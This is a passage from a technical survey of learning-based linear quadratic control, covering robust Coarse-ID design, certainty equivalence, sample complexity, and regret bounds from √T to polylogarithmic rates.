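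Corollary 4.3 inserts the error bounds of Proposition 1.1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(J − J*) / J* ≤ C₀ σ_w Ψ (1/√λ_G + ‖K*‖/σ_u) √((n + p) log(1/δ) / N)

provided that

N ≥ C₁ (n + p) σ_w² Ψ² (1/λ_G + ‖K*‖²/σ_u²) log(1/δ)

where C₀ and C₁ are universal constants and λ_G is the smallest eigenvalue of the state covariance in Proposition 1.1. A large λ_G makes A easy to estimate. The norm of K* multiplies the error in B because that error only matters to the extent that the controller uses the inputs. Ψ measures how strongly the optimal closed loop amplifies disturbances, which now include the effects of model error.

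Lowering one of these factors can raise another. Dean and colleagues observe that stable, well-damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate, and that unstable ones are the reverse, so the bound is best somewhere in between. The cost matrices can create a similar tradeoff. A large penalty on control effort makes K* small, but it can also slow the closed loop's recovery from disturbances, which increases Ψ. In the scalar example, the gain has magnitude 0.042, but Ψ is about 31.

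### How much data the guarantee needs

With the values from the previous section, ε_A ≈ 20/√N and ε_B ≈ 71/√N, the theorem's condition for the scalar example becomes

(20 + 0.042 × 71) × 30.8 / √N ≤ 1/5

so the guarantee starts at about 12.6 million rollouts (our arithmetic, as are the other figures in this part). Even then, it only limits J to twice its optimal value, and the average cost to four times the optimum. A guarantee within 10 percent of the optimal cost would take about 5 billion rollouts.

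Most of this comes from the loose constants in Proposition 1.1. The condition holds from about 14,000 rollouts with the 2026 bound of Simpson and colleagues, which uses all the data, and from about 3,600 with the large-sample values that the bootstrap approximates.

The theorem also requires far more rollouts than the program needs to have a solution. If the estimates are close to the truth, the robust program is solvable from about 8,400 rollouts at the latest, even with the bounds of Proposition 1.1. The proof requires K* to satisfy the robustness constraint, and K* tolerates little estimation error because its closed loop is so slow. The solver can choose a stronger controller. With a gain of −1.01, for instance, each disturbance disappears from the closed loop after one step, at about 23 times the optimal cost. So an engineer can have a certified stabilizing controller long before Theorem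 4.1 bounds its cost. The program's optimal value is also a valid upper bound on J, and the engineer can compute it without knowing K* or Ψ.

### Versions a computer can solve

The robust program has infinitely many unknowns because the responses go on forever. Dean and colleagues give two finite versions, both semidefinite programs, a class of convex problems that standard solvers can handle.

One version keeps only the first L terms of each response, making it a finite impulse response. An extra matrix accounts for the missing tail, and its norm counts towards γ. Theorem 5.1 shows that truncation at most doubles the bound, to 10ζ, if the errors are small enough and L is large enough. If the powers of A + BK* shrink at least as fast as Cρᵗ, the theorem requires L ≥ 4 log(C/ζ)/(1 − ρ), which grows only logarithmically as the errors shrink. This requirement is also pessimistic. For the scalar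 system with ζ = 0.1 it is about 280 terms, but 32 were enough in the simulations of a similar system.

The other version uses a fixed gain K. This makes the problem nonconvex again, because one matrix must certify the cost and another must certify robustness, and both interact with K. The common Lyapunov relaxation requires the two matrices to be equal, which makes the problem convex after a change of variables. The program is smaller and the controller simpler, but the LQR cost is slightly higher.

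### The three-state simulations

The main simulations use the three-state system from the bootstrap tests. Every diagonal entry of A is 1.01, the entries linking neighbouring states are 0.01, and the two linking the first and third states are zero. B and R are the identity, and Q is 0.001 times the identity. Recht calls this system his "very fake datacenter model". The states are the temperatures of three server racks, which heat up under load and pass some heat to their neighbours, and each input is the cooling of one rack. The high penalty on inputs represents an operator who wants to reduce the electricity bill.

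Dean and colleagues repeated the identification experiment 100 times for each amount of data, using six-step rollouts. From each fitted model they designed a nominal controller, a finite impulse response controller with L = 32, and a common Lyapunov controller. They ran each robust design twice, once with the true estimation errors and once with the bootstrap bounds.

After 60 rollouts, the nominal controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases. Matni, in *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, labels the nominal curve in the same experiment "melt 10% of the time", apparently for larger amounts of data. The robust designs produced stabilizing controllers from few rollouts, and using bootstrap bounds instead of the true errors raised their cost only modestly. But when the nominal controller stabilized the system, it often had a lower cost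 than the robust ones.

If the error bounds are too large, the robust program has no solution, and the engineer learns this before running the controller. A nominal design always returns a gain but does not show whether it is safe. The engineer can test that gain by computing the bound on ‖Δ̂‖ for it, but a bound above 1 does not prove that the gain is unsafe.

Dean and colleagues also tried fixing γ at 0.999, so that the solver minimized the nominal cost subject only to robust stability. This reduced the excess cost nearly tenfold compared with searching for the best γ. The scalar table shows a similar improvement. Dean and colleagues had no sample complexity guarantee for this variant and left proving one as an open problem. Mania and colleagues later explained the improvement.

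Recht also ran the data-centre example with model-free methods, which learn a controller or a value function without fitting A and B. Even with about ten times as much data, these methods performed far worse than the model-based designs.

### Conservatism

Dean and colleagues describe their own error model as very coarse. They use only a bound on the size of the errors in A and B, and ignore that these errors act linearly and stay constant over time. As a result, the design also protects against errors that change at every step. They suggest that integral quadratic constraints, which describe uncertainty in more detail, could lead to less cautious controllers.

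How much this matters depends on the system. For one state and a fixed gain that leaves the closed-loop coefficient between 0 and 1, the stability test with the best α is exact, meaning it rejects a gain only if some system within the bounds would be unstable. All the excess caution in the scalar table therefore comes from the cost bound. With more states, the stability test can also reject safe controllers.

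An independent experiment suggests that the problem gets worse with dimension. Umenberger and Schön (2018), in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, reran the three-state example and extended it to 12 states. Their alternative method samples 100 plausible models from the data and minimizes the average cost over them. With only five rollouts, the robust designs usually failed to produce a stabilizing controller for the three-state system, while the sampling method succeeded in most trials.

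With 50 rollouts, they tested each controller on 5,000 new models from the 95% confidence region. The figures are medians over 50 experiments.

| Controller | Unstable models, 3 states | Unstable models, 12 states | No controller found, 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true system | 61.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Nominal | 28.75% | 94.28% | 0% |
| Robust (worst-case, fixed gain) | 0% | 0% | 46% |
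| Sampling | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0% |

The first row shows that the best controller for the true system fails on most of the models that the data allow, so any method that must stabilize all of them has to use a substantially different controller. The sampling method lacks a complete guarantee, but it always found a controller. It also did better with little data on a physical inverted pendulum, where the robust programs had no solution.

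Later comparisons gave similar results. According to *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (2021), robust designs are typically better at ensuring stability when they are feasible, but perform much worse when uncertainty is small. Recht solved the three-state programs on a laptop in well under a second, but *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) argues that robust synthesis is hard to scale. Domain randomization, which also optimizes over sampled models, can use gradient methods that extend to large and nonlinear systems. The paper's experiments suggest that domain randomization may become reliable with an amount of data between what robust control and certainty equivalence require.

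## Faster rates, regret and lower bounds, 2018 to 2026

In Coarse-ID control, the engineer finishes experimenting before running the controller. In May 2018 the same five authors adapted the method to a system that keeps running while its controller improves. They measured the controller by its regret, which includes performance lost while experimenting, so it has to limit that loss as well as learn quickly.

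### Learning while controlling

The algorithm of Dean and colleagues runs in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. During an epoch it applies one controller and adds random exploration noise to the input. At the end it repeats the steps of Coarse-ID control on that epoch's data to get the next controller. Every epoch uses a robust design, although some later papers call the algorithm certainty equivalent. Certainty equivalence appears only as a baseline in the experiments.

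The algorithm needs exploration noise because data collected with a fixed gain, u = Kx, determine only the sum A + BK, not A and B separately. The noise also adds to the cost, so the algorithm reduces its variance in proportion to T^(−1/3) as the epochs lengthen.

With high probability, the regret is at most of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the average excess cost per step falls like T^(−1/3). Dean and colleagues knew of no earlier polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed sublinear regret with high probability. The optimistic algorithm of 2011 had a better rate, √T, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently.

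The guarantee has practical limits. The algorithm starts from a stabilizing controller, which the offline method can supply, but it also needs the norm of K* and constants describing how fast the optimal closed loop settles, none of which an engineer would know. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)¹⁶, where ρ is the decay rate of the optimal closed loop. By our calculation, this factor is about 10²⁴ for the scalar example from the earlier sections. Dean and colleagues attribute the dependence on ρ to their proof technique.

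Their experiments were more encouraging. Over 500 runs of the three-state system, with a heavier penalty on the state than before, the robust algorithm had about the same regret as its competitors. These included a heuristic form of optimism and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and acts on it. The robust controllers had a lower long-run cost if the engineer stopped adapting and kept the current controller. All the methods used the true estimation errors instead of bounds.

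Dean and colleagues also proved that this algorithm's expected regret is at least of order T^(2/3), because its exploration noise, with variance T^(−1/3), adds regret of that order over T steps however good the controller is. More generally, their result suggests that an algorithm with regret of order T^α cannot estimate A and B faster than T^(−α/2). An algorithm with √T regret would therefore estimate them no faster than T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/3) for this algorithm. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach √T regret remained open.

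### Certainty equivalence has a quadratic excess cost

In the same month, Recht observed that nominal control seems to work well in industry, although it often failed in his data-centre example. He asked for reasonable assumptions under which the nominal controller stabilizes the system, and expected that finding them would require a difficult analysis of how the Riccati equation responds to errors.

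Mania and colleagues carried out such an analysis in 2019. Their starting point is an exact formula. If C(K) is the average cost of a stabilizing gain K on the true system, then

C(K) − C(K*) = tr( Σ_K (K − K*)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (K − K*) )

where Σ_K is the long-run covariance of the state under K. The excess cost is quadratic in the error of the gain, because K* is a minimum and the cost is flat there. They then proved that small errors in A and B change the Riccati solution P, and hence the gain, by an amount at most proportional to the error. If both model errors are at most ε, the excess cost is therefore of order ε².

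In the scalar example (a = 1.01, b = 1, with b known), estimating a as 1.00 raises the average cost by 7.3 percent. Halving the error to 0.005 lowers the excess to 1.7 percent, about a quarter as much (our arithmetic). For the robust controller, the bound on excess cost in Theorem 4.1 of the 2017 paper is only linear in the estimation error ε. Since ε falls like 1/√N with N rollouts, the guaranteed excess cost falls like 1/N for certainty equivalence and like 1/√N for the robust controller.

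The guarantee with the faster rate holds only when the estimation error is much smaller than the robust guarantee allows. Let Γ be one more than the largest norm among A, B, P and K*. The bound for certainty equivalence contains Γ¹⁵, while the robust bound, written in the same terms, contains Γ². Mania and colleagues concluded that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

In the scalar example, the explicit constants require an error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which would take about 10¹⁴ rollouts even with the large-sample error values, whereas Theorem 4.1 applies from about 3,600 rollouts. Neither is the number of rollouts at which certainty equivalence starts to work, since with *b* known it stabilizes this system whenever *a* is underestimated by less than 0.053. An engineer can instead apply the robust stability test of the previous section to the nominal gain, which passes from about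 150 rollouts if the estimates are close to the truth. All of these figures are our own calculations.

The same analysis explains why the stability-only variant of the robust program, with γ fixed at 0.999, worked well in the 2017 simulations. Once the error bounds are small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller already satisfies the stability constraint, so the program returns it. The variant then achieves the quadratic rate, and it still protects against instability when data are scarce.

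### Where T^(2/3) and √T come from

Whether the excess cost is linear or quadratic in the estimation error determines the regret. The following estimates ignore constants, dimensions and logarithms. In an epoch of T steps, exploration noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to the cost of each step, or Tσ² in total. If the process noise has variance 1, the estimation error at the end of the epoch is about 1/(σ√T). This error adds to the cost of every step in the next epoch, which has similar length.

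| Quantity | Robust bound, 2018 | Certainty equivalence, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Model error ε | 1/(σ√T) | 1/(σ√T) |
| Excess cost per step | ε | ε² |
| Total cost of model error | √T/σ | 1/σ² |
| Total cost of exploration | Tσ² | Tσ² |
| σ² that balances the two | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/2) |
| Regret | T^(2/3) | T^(1/2) |

In the robust column, setting √T/σ equal to Tσ² gives σ³ = T^(−1/2), so σ² = T^(−1/3) and both terms equal T^(2/3). In the other column, setting 1/σ² equal to Tσ² gives σ⁴ = 1/T, and both terms equal √T. Because the epochs double in length, the last few account for most of the total, so the whole run has the same rate as a single epoch. Over a million steps, the two rates come to 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

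The 2019 algorithm is therefore simpler than the robust one and has a better rate. It applies the nominal controller with a little added noise and refits the model from time to time. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and coauthors with first noticing that this method achieves √T regret. In 2019, Cohen, Koren and Mansour reached the same rate with a polynomial-time algorithm by relaxing the optimistic method's hard optimization problem to a semidefinite program.

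### Why √T is the limit when A and B are unknown

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can in general achieve regret that grows only like log T. Researchers had some reason to hope for logarithmic regret, because it is common in online optimization when the cost curves upward in every direction, as it does in LQR.

Their argument uses systems that look the same under good control. Let K be the optimal gain for (A, B), and for some small matrix Δ consider the system (A − ΔK, B + Δ). Under the gain K, its closed loop is

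(A − ΔK) + (B + Δ)K = A + BK

The changes cancel, so the states and inputs have exactly the same distribution on both systems, but the best gains generally differ. In the scalar example, K ≈ −0.042, and Δ = 0.5 gives a second system with a ≈ 1.031 and b = 1.5. Both systems have a closed-loop coefficient of 0.968 and an average cost of 0.0439 under this gain. On the second system, a gain of −0.057 would lower the cost to 0.0402. A controller that stays at −0.042 therefore has a cost 9 percent above the one at −0.057, and no amount of data collected at −0.042 would reveal the difference (our arithmetic).

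To tell the systems apart, the controller has to depart from u = Kx. Let E be the sum of its squared departures when the true system is (A, B). These departures add regret of order E, and they are the only evidence about Δ, so the controller cannot reliably detect a Δ smaller than about 1/√E. If the true system has a Δ of that size, the controller behaves as though Δ were zero. Its gain is then wrong by an amount proportional to Δ, which adds regret of about TΔ² = T/E over T steps. Since E and T/E cannot both be smaller than √T, the regret on one of the two systems is at least of order √T.

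With n states and p inputs, the full lower bound is of order √(p²nT) for nondegenerate systems. Simchowitz and Foster matched it using certainty equivalence with continual exploration, up to logarithmic factors and system-dependent constants. Process noise alone is enough to estimate A + BK quickly, so exploration noise is needed only to estimate the np remaining directions.

Their upper bound holds for every stabilizable system, that is, every system that some controller can stabilize. The explicit 2019 regret result assumed controllability, the stronger condition that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. The new analysis also replaces the long list of system constants with the norm of P, and one version lets the learner check from the estimates whether the nominal controller is safe. This answers Recht's question directly, but the check is conservative. In the scalar example, the simplified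 condition requires an error below about 10⁻¹⁰ (our arithmetic, after rescaling the state to meet the theorem's assumptions).

### When logarithmic regret is possible

The worst case depends on the engineer knowing nothing about A and B. If B is known, for instance, Δ must be zero and the lookalike systems disappear. Several papers had found polylogarithmic regret (a power of log T) under assumptions of this kind. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, gave a condition that separates the fast cases from the slow ones when the matrices are a known offset plus a linear function of some unknown parameters.

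A change in the parameters is invisible if it leaves the closed loop under the optimal gain unchanged. Controller identifiability holds if every invisible change also leaves the optimal gain unchanged, to first order. The learner then need not learn parts of the system that don't affect the best controller.

Liu considered an engineer who already knows a model within a distance of order T^(−1/4) of the truth. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is of order √T if the condition fails at the known model, and of order log T if it holds. This regret stays bounded if no small parameter change affects the optimal gain to first order. The condition is demanding because, with a positive penalty on every input and an invertible A, it holds only if data collected under optimal control identify all the unknown parts of A and B.

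In November 2026, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee showed in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that the cost function can relax this requirement. Their scalar example is x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), with a and b both unknown and nonzero. Under optimal feedback, the learner can determine only a + bK*, so it cannot detect a change in a and b that satisfies Δa + K*Δb = 0. With a positive input penalty, such a change alters the optimal gain, and controller identifiability fails. With no input penalty, the best controller cancels the state, so K* = −a/b. The undetectable changes then multiply a and b by the same factor, which leaves −a/b unchanged, so the learner does not need to determine a and b separately.

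For systems that satisfy the condition, Vignola and colleagues proved that their algorithm has expected regret of order log² T. It explores for a period of order log T, then applies the nominal controller and keeps refitting the model without adding more noise. It needs an initial stabilizing controller, rough bounds on the system and the value of T. If the state grows too large or the fitted model has no suitable controller, the algorithm returns permanently to the initial controller.

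The constant in this bound grows as a system approaches one where the condition fails. To show that this is unavoidable, Vignola and colleagues studied a two-state family in which an unknown number θ, between −0.05 and 0.05, affects only B. At θ = 0 the optimal input is zero, which reveals nothing about θ, and controller identifiability fails. The worst-case regret over the family is at least of order √T, even without an input penalty. This lower bound still holds if θ = 0 is excluded, although every remaining system satisfies the condition. The log² T rate therefore applies to each fixed system that satisfies the condition, but a learner who cannot rule out systems near one where it fails may still face √T regret over a given horizon.

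Engineers usually cannot check the condition before learning begins, but prior knowledge sometimes guarantees it. When inputs are not penalized, it is enough to know the directions in which they can push the state, without knowing how strongly. For a pole balanced on a cart, knowing the pole's length is enough. In simulations of 700,000 steps, a learner with this knowledge had regret consistent with the theory, while regret grew visibly faster for a learner without it.

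### Robust and nominal design compared again

For a single offline design, 1/√N and 1/N are the rates researchers had proved, and the contrast between them may exaggerate the difference between the controllers. In the scalar example with fixed gains and estimates that happen to be exactly right, the robust program's excess cost is 141 percent after 60 rollouts, about 4 percent after 6,000 and about 0.05 percent after 600,000 (our arithmetic, using large-sample error bounds). The drop from 6,000 to 600,000 rollouts is close to the hundredfold drop expected from a 1/N rate. At 600,000 rollouts, the bound in Theorem 4.1 is still 16 percent.

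*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves a 1/N rate for a different robust design, which minimizes the largest gap to the optimal cost over a confidence ellipsoid. The paper compares it with certainty equivalence and domain randomization through two matrices. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses wrong parameters, and F, the Fisher information, measures how much one rollout reveals about them. The leading terms, up to universal constants, are:

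| Method | Leading term of the excess cost bound | System-dependent part of the data requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |

Here d is the number of unknown parameters (18 for the three-state system) and r measures how much model error a single controller can tolerate. Wagenmaker and coauthors showed in 2021 that no method can improve on tr(HF⁻¹)/N asymptotically, so certainty equivalence and domain randomization are both efficient with enough data. The robust bound is larger, by a factor of about d if one combination of parameters accounts for nearly all the risk. The paper conjectures that this gap reflects a real difference in performance, but has no lower bound to prove it.

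The last column offers tentative support for robust control when data are scarce. The data requirements are sufficient conditions, and the methods may work with far less data. In the worst case 1/r² can be as large as ‖P‖¹⁰, though it is often much smaller. The high powers in the domain randomization row are probably an artifact of the proof, since the method needed less data than certainty equivalence in the paper's own experiments.

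In *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound on the excess cost of any controller designed from offline data. The bound is higher when the optimal cost is high and when the system is hard to excite. For some classes of systems it grows exponentially with the number of states, so even a method whose excess cost falls as 1/N can need an impractical number of experiments.

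### Constraints and output feedback

Work in 2018 brought the original approach closer to real equipment. In a server-farm simulation, Dean and colleagues limited the state response in their adaptive algorithm, which prevented the large deviations that occurred without the limit. Later that year, Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht designed controllers that are guaranteed to keep the state and input within limits despite model error, even while exciting the system to learn about it. *Finite-Data Performance Guarantees for the Output-Feedback Control of an Unknown System* (Boczar, Matni and Recht, 2018) covers systems whose whole state the controller does not observe, with one input, one output and a finite impulse response of known length r. After m experiments with measurement noise of variance σ², the paper's robust controller stabilizes the true system with high probability, and its cost exceeds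 the optimum by at most order √(σ²r/m). The cost here is the largest amplification of a disturbance, rather than the average cost used in LQR.

The 2019 analysis also covers output feedback with a quadratic cost, where the excess cost is again quadratic in the model error. But partial observation can make the constants much larger. Control theorists have known since the 1970s that an optimal output-feedback controller can be arbitrarily fragile. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound for learning from offline data in this setting and applies it to classical fragile examples, showing when fragility also means that learning needs a lot of data. Its results suggest that certainty equivalence is asymptotically optimal here too.

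In online control with partial observation, regret can grow at rates other than log T and √T. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, showed that the best worst-case regret over a fixed family of models can stay bounded or grow logarithmically, as a fractional power of T such as T^(1/3), or linearly. Linear regret occurs, for example, when the cost depends on a part of the state that the sensors never measure, and the best input depends on an unknown link between that part and the measured part. If the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, with a positive penalty on each, the best worst-case regret grows no faster than √T.
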